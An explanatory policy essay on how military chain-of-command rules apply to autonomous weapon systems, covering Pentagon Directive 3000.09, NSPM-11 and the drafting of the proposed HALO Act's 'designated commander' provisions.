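# Chain-of-command rules for military operations with autonomous weapon systems

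## How chains of command work and where autonomous weapons enter them

In a military chain of command, orders pass from a head of government through ministers, generals and junior officers to the people who carry them out, and reports return the same way. Chain-of-command rules specify who in the chain may authorise an attack, who may call it off and who is accountable for it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets with no further human action. Such weapons are hard to fit into chain-of-command rules, which mostly assume that a person makes each decision. One proposed solution, in a US Senate bill of June 2026 called the HALO Act, is to assign each decision in an operation with autonomous weapons to the level of command that would make it in the same operation without them. Judging that proposal requires knowing how the ordinary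 chain of command works and which parts of it a machine can displace.

### What the chain is for

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on artificial intelligence in national security, defines a chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. The definition applies only within the memorandum, but it is a fair statement of the common understanding. Every link in the chain is a person, put there by someone with the power to do so.

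The chain of command directs thousands of people toward one plan. It also provides accountability, because anyone asking why a unit did something can follow the orders up to the person who decided. And it keeps soldiers under civilian control. The White House traces public trust in the military to an unbroken line that starts with the democratic process and runs through civilian and military leaders to the troops.

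In 1980 a US mission to rescue hostages from Iran failed, and in 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 US service members in Beirut. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some observers blamed failures like these partly on confusion over whether the individual services or the joint commanders were in charge of operations. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which set up the present arrangement.

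### Two chains in the United States

The US Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* describes a single chain of command that splits below the Secretary of Defense into an operational branch and an administrative branch.

The operational chain directs forces in the field. Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a permanent headquarters that controls forces from several services, such as Central Command for the Middle East. The President may send orders through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, but the Chairman is not part of this chain and has no command authority over the forces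 that receive them.

Congress fixed very little of the chain of command below the combatant commander. Section 164 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code authorizes that officer to prescribe the rest of the chain, employ forces as the officer considers necessary, assign command functions to subordinates, suspend them from duty, and convene courts-martial. The command's own orders, rather than the statute, therefore determine whether a colonel or a general must approve a given strike, and those orders are often secret.

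The administrative chain recruits, trains and equips forces. It runs from the President and the Secretary of Defense to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose departments supply units to the combatant commands. A drone company therefore has one set of superiors who tell it where to fight and another who bought its drones and trained its crews.

An autonomous weapon passes through both the administrative and the operational chain of command. The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It makes the service secretaries responsible for designing and testing the weapons and for certifying that operators have the right training. Combatant commanders must then use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. This division of labour affects who decides to shoot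 much more with a weapon that finds its own targets than with a rifle, because people in the administrative chain decide, perhaps years before the battle, what the weapon will recognise as a target.

Congress may change part of this command structure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for 2027 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

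### Lending authority and keeping responsibility

Units often fight under a headquarters other than the one they belong to, so armed forces have graded terms for how much authority is transferred. Full command is the complete set of powers, including discipline and administration. Under *AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for conducting joint operations, member states always keep full command of the people they contribute. They commonly transfer operational control, which lets the receiving commander use the force within an agreed plan but usually not break it up. Tactical control is narrower still. *Joint Staff Organization*, an old US Army course text, describes it as the detailed and usually local direction of movements needed to do an assigned mission, without authority over the unit's organisation, administration or supply.

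Suppose the US Army lends a drone company to a NATO force. The United States keeps full command and can discipline the company's captain. A NATO general with operational control gives the company its missions under the alliance's plan. A brigade commander with tactical control tells it which road to watch tonight.

Delegation is a different act. A commander who delegates gives a subordinate in the same chain the authority to decide something. NATO attaches conditions to this. Nobody can delegate more authority than they received, the commander who delegated can change the terms at any time, and commanders "always retain responsibility" for what they hand down. The subordinate, meanwhile, answers to the superior for carrying out the task. So when a colonel lets a captain approve strikes, the captain becomes answerable to the colonel, and the colonel remains as answerable to the general as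 before. Authority moves down the chain and responsibility accumulates along it. (Command responsibility, despite its name, is a narrower legal doctrine about a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes.)

Two further principles shape how authority is divided. Unity of command means that one commander is responsible for a campaign and can expect to control the forces allotted to it. NATO concedes that unity of command weakens when civilian agencies and other partners take part, and that the commander must then negotiate a common purpose instead of ordering it. Mission command means stating the purpose of a task and letting subordinates choose how to achieve it. NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's most general statement of doctrine, includes mission command among the tenets of joint operations. *AJP-3* likewise advises delegating to the lowest level possible, because a force that refers every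 choice upwards is slow.

Rules of engagement limit how far decisions can be passed down. They are orders from higher command on when, where and against whom units may use force. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, authorises them when it approves the operational plan. A commander at any level can request a change, with reasons, but only the Council can grant it. Individuals and units keep the right to defend themselves under the rules. Member states may add their own restrictions, and some forbid deadly force to protect property.

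Engagement authority is the power to order or permit an attack on a target, held at a stated level of command. Rules of engagement determine whether the force may attack a given kind of target, and engagement authority determines who must approve the attack. A higher headquarters that worries about civilian deaths can keep the same rules but move engagement authority up a level.

### One strike, step by step

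Soldiers call the path from spotting a possible target to attacking it a kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the think tank CNAS, describes it as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. The invented example that follows shows how many people make decisions along the way. Its command levels are plausible for a land campaign, but a combatant commander could set them differently.

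A brigade is holding a stretch of front. One of its drone operators sees a long vehicle under some trees and decides it is worth reporting. At brigade headquarters, an intelligence officer studies the video and judges the vehicle to be an enemy rocket launcher. This judgment matters a great deal. CNAS cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those mistakes, but they also did most of the identifying, so the figure cannot show how well a machine would have done.

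The operations officer keeps the drone on the vehicle, which means giving up another search. The strike request then goes to the brigade commander, who holds engagement authority in this case. The commander checks the target against the rules of engagement, listens to a legal adviser and reads the staff's estimate of how many civilians the blast might hurt. If the estimate were above the division's limit, the request would have to go to the division commander. It is below the limit, and the brigade commander approves the strike.

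A fires officer now chooses rocket artillery over an aircraft and makes sure no friendly helicopter is in the way. The battery commander gives the order and a crew fires. Until the crew fires, the strike is easy to stop. If a bus pulls up beside the target launcher, the drone operator reports it and the brigade commander cancels the strike. After a strike, the operator and the intelligence officer report what the rockets hit. The brigade commander then decides whether to fire again and whether to report possible civilian harm to higher command.

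The commander was the only one of these people with the authority to order the attack, but relied on judgements that several others had already made, any of whom could have spoken up.

### Which steps the machines take

The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by one step in this sequence, target selection, which it defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An autonomous weapon system can select targets and then attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system, once activated, is intended to engage only targets that an operator has already selected. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but no replacement had appeared publicly by early December, so these are still the working definitions.

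A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. Homing torpedoes have worked roughly this way since 1943. The operator may also choose a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, and not just a model of tank. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces dropped in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each picks out an armoured vehicle by itself. According to CNAS, the Pentagon treats even weapons of this type as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group.

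According to CNAS, the user of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target before activating the weapon, while an autonomous weapon selects its target after the user activates it. One American design, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, more than two thousand times the area a CBU-105 covers. It could attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

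Other autonomous weapons did enter service. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have had automatic modes since the 1980s, for raids too large for human operators to handle. The Pentagon classes them as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning that a person watches and can break off an engagement. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025, according to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence considers it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator control.

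Decision-support systems are software that proposes, ranks or assigns targets or courses of action but does not itself fire. They too have existed for decades. From the late 1950s, the American air-defence network SAGE combined radar reports into tracks of incoming aircraft and showed its operators which defences were within range. Today's systems do similar work with many more kinds of data. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it appears not to cover most such software. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for closing that gap by treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

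Set against the strike on the rocket launcher, the three kinds of system take over different steps:

| Step | Ordinary strike | With decision support | With a semi-autonomous weapon | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Drone operator | Software flags objects in the video | Operator, sometimes with the weapon's own sensors | Weapon, inside a search area that a person set |
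| Identify | Intelligence officer | Software suggests, officer confirms | Person, sometimes with the weapon's help | Weapon, by matching against stored target types |
| Select the target | Brigade commander | Software ranks, commander chooses | Commander or operator | Weapon |
| Choose the means | Fires officer | Software suggests, officer chooses | Fires officer | Person, before anyone knows the exact target |
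| Attack | Battery crew | Battery crew | Person launches, weapon homes in | Weapon |
| Call it off | Brigade commander | Brigade commander | Person, until launch or while a data link lasts | Operator, if the design allows it and the link holds |
| Assess | Operator, intelligence officer, commander | The same people, with software comparing images | The same people | The same people, if anything was watching |

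Real weapons do not always fit one category. Anduril's Altius drones can by some measures run the whole sequence themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator who only supervises. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. Tan concludes in Just Security that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on a choice to let it act alone. The Pentagon's definition is a little stricter. It covers weapons that *can* select targets, so a weapon that lets either a person or the machine select them counts as autonomous when officials review it for approval. In the field, though, Tan's point holds. Whoever is authorized to switch modes is making a command decision, even if it looks like a setting on a screen, because the mode determines whether a person or the machine will select the next target.

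An operation can also move from semi-autonomous towards autonomous while the weapons are in flight, without anyone changing an order. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, so the formation the brigade commander selected no longer exists. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. If the drones search the area for single tanks, they may find the right ones or tanks that were never part of the group.

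A commander can narrow such gaps with control measures, which are limits set in advance on a weapon's targets, area, time and permitted actions. In effect, these change the kind of decision the commander makes. In the ordinary strike, the brigade commander approved an attack on one vehicle, with its picture on the screen. With an autonomous weapon, the same commander might approve attacks on rocket launchers in a certain valley between nine and ten in the morning, and the weapon might then hit a vehicle that no one in the brigade has seen.

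The commander chose the category of target, the place and the time, and an operator launched the weapon. Engineers and officials in the administrative chain, who take no orders from the brigade, determined what the weapon's sensors would recognize as a rocket launcher. Under NATO's principle, the commander is responsible whatever happens. But that principle developed for delegation from one person to another, and the weapon is not a person in the chain of command. This leaves open whose decision it is when a machine takes a step that a person used to take.

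## The view that existing command rules are enough

One view is that when a machine selects the target, the decision belongs to whoever ordered the machine's use. On this view, a missile that picks its own target is like any other missile, because someone in the chain of command sends it, under orders and rules of engagement from someone higher up. Armed forces therefore need no special rule about who answers for the result. The Pentagon takes this position, and two officers who taught international law at the US Naval War College have argued for it at length.

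### The case for leaving the rules alone

The Pentagon's position is that the people who operate an AI tool and the commanders above them are responsible for using it lawfully, and that no responsibility lies "within the software itself", a defence official said in a statement for NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On this view, a commander whose drone destroys the wrong vehicle cannot escape blame by saying that the algorithm chose it.

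This view has a fairly solid legal basis. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. A weapon may determine facts, such as whether an object matches a stored target type. But a person must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and keeps that duty however advanced the weapon is.

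Cherry and Johnson also argue that commanders are used to controlling things whose exact actions they cannot foresee. A Marine officer gives a platoon its mission and purpose, and the platoon works out the details within the law, the rules of engagement and standing orders. A commander can similarly limit an autonomous weapon's targets, range, flight time and use of munitions. Some weapons already work like this, such as the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars, and the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. In each case a person decides to use the weapon against that class of target, and the weapon selects which individual targets to hit.

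Their argument is most detailed on joint targeting, the US procedure for matching weapons to targets. For example, a commander who wants to open a path for aircraft through enemy air defences sets that objective, and the staff list the radars worth attacking and check that each is a lawful target. They compare the available weapons, perhaps including an autonomous drone, and estimate the civilian harm from each. The commander then approves, changes or rejects the plan. Approval requires a good-faith belief that the harm to civilians will not be excessive, and it lapses if new information undermines that belief before the attack. Units then carry out the strikes and assess the results. An autonomous drone needs the same approval as the other weapons.

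This works well if the staff know where the radars are, but less well if the commander sends the drone to find them. US doctrine has a faster procedure for such targets of opportunity, in which the unit that finds one checks that it is lawful, matches a weapon to it and puts the options to the commander. A drone that finds and attacks a radar on its own skips the last step. Cherry and Johnson do not settle whether a machine may validate targets without a person. They expect commanders to judge civilian harm themselves and to use such weapons where there are few civilians, such as the high seas or empty desert, or where precautions can keep the risk low. That is a good answer for ships and many radars, but it is less help to a brigade hunting rocket launchers among villages.

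The view also fits the freedom Congress has given combatant commanders to arrange the chain of command below them. A law that fixed the approval level for autonomous weapons would take away discretion that commanders have over most other weapons.

Cherry and Johnson wrote before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The core of the directive did not change, according to the official Pentagon news item *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), so their argument still applies.

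### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Much of the directive consists of engineering requirements for meeting that standard. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions are performed by the operator and which by the system. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

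A separate provision requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This is the closest the directive comes to a general rule for the chain of command. It treats authorising, directing and operating as separate jobs, but gives them all the same duty and specifies no rank for any of them.

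The directive is much more specific about who approves the weapons themselves. An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews. The first comes before formal development, roughly when a programme moves from maturing its technology to building the system. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon at this stage. The second review comes before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations. For this review, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

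At the first review, the officials mostly examine plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. By the second review, tests must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogramme the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and training and doctrine must be ready for the troops who will use it. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

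The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews, and these go through ordinary procurement approval instead. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, and some autonomous weapons that a human operator supervises and can stop. The supervised weapons may defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, or protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Every exemption for autonomous weapons is limited to attacks on objects, so an autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs senior approval unless the department waives that requirement.

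The Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant that waiver in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the reviewing officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The criticism is strongest in a major war, when commanders could describe almost any new weapon as urgent. Congressional drafters have responded with a provision on notifying Congress of such waivers (reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

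The directive's detail thins out as a weapon gets closer to being fired:

| Decision | Who makes it under the directive |
|---|---|
| Begin formal development | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, with the Vice Chairman |
| Field the weapon | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, with the Vice Chairman |
| Waive the senior reviews | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
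| Certify operators' training | Service secretaries and the heads of certain other defence organisations |
| Use an exempt weapon outside its exemption | The senior reviewers must approve first |
| Authorise a particular mission | No level specified |
| Set the mission's targets, area and hours | No level specified |
| Call off an attack | The operator, if the weapon is operator-supervised; otherwise no level specified |

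Combatant commanders must enforce the limits on exempt weapons. For example, if the department exempted a gun for shooting down missiles, a commander could not set it to attack soldiers without going back to the senior reviewers. But within a weapon's approved use, the directive would let a combatant commander reserve every launch for a general or leave every launch to captains.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that this is what a policy on developing and fielding weapons should look like. Rules of engagement and operational orders set approval levels for rifles and bombers, and they can do the same for autonomous drones. The directive also requires doctrine and tactical procedures for each weapon. These could specify a rank, but the directive does not require that, and outsiders have little means of finding out whether they do. Human Rights Watch reported that a Pentagon spokesperson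 said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

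### Is a human always in the loop?

In the same statement to NOTUS, the defence official made the stronger claim that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If that were true, a person would approve each target, and much of the worry about command would disappear.

The directive does not require a human in the loop. Cherry and Johnson explain that a person is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for human approval before it continues, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but the person can step in. An autonomous weapon by definition need not wait for approval of each target, and the directive sets out how to get one fielded. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required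 a human in the loop. The revised text does not contain the phrase "human in the loop" either.

The claim is also historically wrong. In the automatic modes of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, the operator has only ever been on the loop, able to stop an engagement but not required to approve each one. The directive exempts such defences from senior review.

The official's statement can be read more charitably in two ways. The official also spoke of keeping a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which might mean only the decision to send the weapon. The statement would then be true, but it would be equally true of an unguided bomb, and it would not establish that a person will choose the target. The official may instead have been describing current practice, which commanders can change without changing any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic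 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, knows of no reports that US forces have deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, though the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. Yet three years later the Pentagon's own statement got a central point wrong. This somewhat weakens the view that existing rules are enough, because the public reassurance relies on a safeguard that the rules do not contain.

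### What counts as appropriate

The directive does set a standard, appropriate levels of human judgement, but does not define it. The 2023 revision again left the phrase without clarification, as the Arms Control Association points out, and Tan finds no formal or agreed definition anywhere else. One commander could therefore insist on approving every vehicle before a drone attacks it, another could let a lieutenant release twenty drones over the same district for an hour, and both could claim to comply.

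The US government left the phrase open on purpose. In a 2016 statement that Tan describes, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so the judgement that matters most comes earlier, when the captain decides whether to switch on the automatic defences. When a drone searches for vehicles near a town, a person has more time to look, and the drone can be wrong in more ways. Requiring approval for each shot could therefore leave the ship defenceless, but it would be reckless to give the drone as much freedom as the ship needs.

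Horowitz adds that he and his colleagues wrote the current text to handle technology that did not exist yet, according to NOTUS. Unclear wording can also make officials too cautious. Before the 2023 revision, some department leaders treated the review process as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, according to Lawfare.

The flexibility argument rules out a single level of human judgement for all weapons, but it does not justify having no requirement to record the level for each one. Senior reviewers already have to verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgement in the way the force plans to use it, and they can hardly do that without some idea of who will decide what. The department could require them to record this in the approval. The approval for a hunting drone might let a company commander launch it inside an area that a brigade commander has set, while the approval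 for a ship's defences might leave the choice of mode to the captain. The rules could still differ between weapons, and commanders would know which one applied.

Congress may not supply that detail. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for AI-planned attacks without defining the phrase. Even Horowitz, who is fairly relaxed about changes to the directive, thinks Congress should legislate to keep people central to decisions about force.

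### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

The White House could have settled some of this in NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. One purpose of the update is to make the Pentagon choose AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

That wording could support different directives. The Pentagon could specify which commanders may authorise which uses of an autonomous weapon. It could also just restate that AI changes nobody's authority, or focus on keeping vendors from interfering with systems that troops depend on, a concern elsewhere in the memorandum. NSPM-11 assigns no approval levels.

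President Trump's national security memorandum on AI holds commanders "responsible and accountable" in a passage about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The passage does not mention attacks, for which commanders are responsible under older law and doctrine. Some descriptions of the memorandum suggest broader provisions on accountability. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

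Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, worried that a rushed update would make things worse. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could exercise judgement. He was concerned about friendly fire, civilian deaths and access to foreign bases. He argued that an ally might close its bases after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

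By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive. It may have finished one without releasing it. The White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so some of the new rules may never become public.

The department has been more open about reorganising its forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which should begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the memo's writers expect the Secretary of Defense to delegate whatever powers are available. The milestones Vincent reports cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not who may authorise an attack.

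## The view that the law should require a matching hierarchy and a named commander

Directive 3000.09 does not specify which level of command authorises a mission, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Some legislators want to put the rules into law instead. The bill that deals most directly with command is the Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 8 June 2026 as S. 4697, with no other sponsor, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require the matching hierarchy and make a particular officer accountable for each attack.

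### What the HALO Act would require

The main provision of the HALO Act, section 3(b)(1), has three parts. Part (A) gives the Secretary 90 days from enactment to issue rules for a clear chain of command in operations that use the weapons the Act covers. The rules must "mirror the chain of command and command hierarchy" of operations without those weapons. Part (B) requires each engagement or class of engagements to have a "designated commander" who is accountable under military and international law, however much AI contributed to finding or choosing the target. Part (C) requires this commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

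Suppose the brigade in the earlier example sends autonomous drones to hunt for rocket launchers in a valley. Under (A), the brigade commander would approve the mission, as with an artillery strike, and would still have to ask the division commander for approval if the expected civilian harm exceeded the division's limit. Under (B), an officer would be accountable for, say, every attack on a launcher in the valley that morning. Under (C), the same officer would have to be in real control of those attacks.

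The phrase "class of engagements" makes this workable, since nobody can assign an officer to each target before the drones have found any. But the Act does not limit how broad a class may be, so it could cover one morning in one valley or, apparently, a whole campaign.

The Act covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons if they use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets or courses of action. It requires control measures for each weapon, and the weapon may not loosen them without explicit human authorisation. The department would have to record targeting data, the system's decision logic, the operators' actions and the designated commander in enough detail for a later review.

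Senior officials would still review weapons under the directive, but they would check that a designated commander can exercise ultimate discretion, judgement and control, rather than look for undefined "appropriate levels of human judgment". This test is still vague, but it at least specifies whose judgement the officials should look for.

### The case for the Act

The law already makes people responsible for attacks, whatever software they use. But Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of the Senate bills, argues that AI can make it harder to hold them accountable in practice. Flawed data, a wrong output, an operator's mistake and poor oversight may all contribute to the same civilian deaths, so everyone involved can blame someone else or the machine.

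Investigators would know whom to question first if a commander were designated, although the causes would be no easier to work out. The commander would also have a strong reason to ask how the weapon performs before sending it out. The wording about AI's contribution rules out the excuse that the algorithm chose the target.

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during this year's war shows why this could matter. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. By July, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. A rule like (B) would have applied only if the strike used a weapon that the Act covers. In that case, it would have settled in advance which officer had to explain the decision, though it might not have saved anyone.

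The case for a matching hierarchy is more practical. Troops already know who may approve an artillery strike, so using the same hierarchy for drones avoids a second set of approval levels. It also helps prevent lower ranks from gaining the authority to approve strikes just because a new weapon is cheap and easy to launch. A lieutenant who needs a colonel's permission to call in rockets on a village should also need it to release a drone swarm there.

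Copying the hierarchy also partly answers the objection that a law would take away combatant commanders' freedom to organise their forces, because Part (A) does not set a single approval level for the whole military. If a combatant commander lets brigades approve strikes in one theatre but requires division approval in another, the rules for autonomous weapons can differ in the same way.

Supporters of legislation also have reasons to distrust a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The order implied that earlier restraints could be reassessed, and Liang links the Senate bills to growing unease about such changes. The HALO Act also has no equivalent of the directive's waiver for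 urgent military need, so a Secretary could not use one to skip the senior reviews.

Miller argued in 2021 for basing human control on command responsibility, the doctrine on commanders' liability for their subordinates' crimes. This approach is attractive because courts already know how to judge a commander's responsibility for troops. To answer for a weapon in a similar way, a commander would need enough information to foresee what it might do and enough power to prevent it. A weapon would fail this test if its commander lacked either, however good its sensors were. The HALO Act likewise joins accountability in (B) to control in (C), and it would be unfair to impose accountability without control.

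This argument depends on (A) requiring something substantial, and it may not. A "chain of command and command hierarchy" could mean only the order of superiors, from the President down to the crew. The Secretary could then comply with a one-page rule stating that drone units report to the same headquarters as everyone else, which they already do. The rules would have to cover engagement authority to match an ordinary operation decision by decision, and the Act does not mention engagement authority.

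### Which officer is the designated commander?

The biggest drafting problem is the definition of the designated commander. Section 2(5) of the HALO Act defines this person as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command who exercises "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon.

Read literally, this refers to the combatant commander, who is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the operational chain. That officer is normally a four-star general or admiral, several levels above the brigade commander in the example.

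The words "or administrative" make the answer even less certain. The senior officer in the drone company's administrative chain may be a four-star general in the United States with no part in the war. The Act has no rule for choosing between the two chains. If the department picked the administrative officer, (C) would require someone outside the operation to control its use of force.

On this literal reading, (C) conflicts with (A). The rules would have to leave the strike to the brigade commander, who decides on it in an ordinary operation, while the Act gave ultimate discretion over the same strike to the combatant commander. The conflict would be worst in a large air campaign. According to Just Security, US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Not all of those attacks would have involved weapons that the Act covers, but an officer who had to judge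 1,000 attacks in a day without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each.

"Ultimate" could also mean only that the combatant commander can set limits and overrule subordinates. That reading would remove the conflict, but combatant commanders already have both powers, so part (C) would add very little. Part (B) would also put the same general's name on every covered strike in the Middle East.

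One of the designated commander's duties is hard to interpret so loosely. Under section 3(c), weapons must be designed to require the commander's "independent review and analysis" before they attack previously unauthorised targets or go materially beyond their area. Suppose the drones spot a launcher well outside the valley. In an ordinary operation, the brigade commander could extend the search within minutes. On the literal reading, the request would have to go to the combatant commander, and the launcher might fire and drive away before the answer came.

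The same provision requires this review before a weapon takes actions "contravening applicable law". Taken literally, this wording suggests a commander could review an unlawful attack and let it proceed. The drafters presumably meant that the weapon must stop and refer the problem to a person. Section 7 separately forbids unlawful uses of AI.

A narrower and more sensible reading is that the designated commander is the most senior officer who actually directs this weapon in this engagement. In the example, that is the brigade commander. The definition supports this reading because it refers to an officer who "exercises" authority, which can mean using it and not just holding it. Part (B) also calls for a designated commander for "each engagement or class of engagements", which would be strange if the commander were always the same general. Designated commanders must also review each weapon's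 training and tactics every quarter, and the weapon's controls must require them to exercise judgement. These duties are plausible for a colonel, but not for an officer who runs a war across a region.

The drafters probably intended the narrower reading, which is the only one that lets the three parts work together. Still, "highest ranking" is an odd way to describe the officer who normally approves a strike. Cautious Pentagon lawyers might send decisions further up the chain of command to be safe, and a department that disliked the Act could choose the literal reading to show that it was unworkable.

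Even the narrower reading does not quite mirror an ordinary hierarchy, because the designated commander must be a commissioned officer. In a firefight, a sergeant leading a squad may decide to fire a missile at an armoured vehicle. If the missile used AI to rank possible targets, the Act would require an officer to exercise ultimate control over the same shot. Congress may well want that extra caution.

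A short amendment to the Act would solve most of this problem by defining the designated commander as the person who holds engagement authority for the attack under the orders in force. The designated commander under part (B) would then be the same person whom part (A) leaves in charge.

### Deadlines and exemptions

A simpler problem with the HALO Act is that its dates conflict. Part (A) makes the chain-of-command rules due 90 days after enactment, but section 11 delays the whole Act until day 180. The Secretary's deadline would therefore pass before the provision setting it took effect. If the rules were late, it is unclear whether anyone could object before day 180.

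The sequence makes practical sense if the drafters wanted commanders to have the rules three months before they had to obey them. In that case, section 11 should exempt (A) from the delay.

Once the Act took effect, the Secretary would have another 180 days to review every covered system already in use. The department would have to stop using any system that the Secretary could not certify as compliant. Yet the plan for fixing such a system must include a justification, "if any", for its continued use. A separate reporting requirement also implies that some non-compliant systems will remain in the field. A commander with such a system therefore could not easily tell whether to stop using it.

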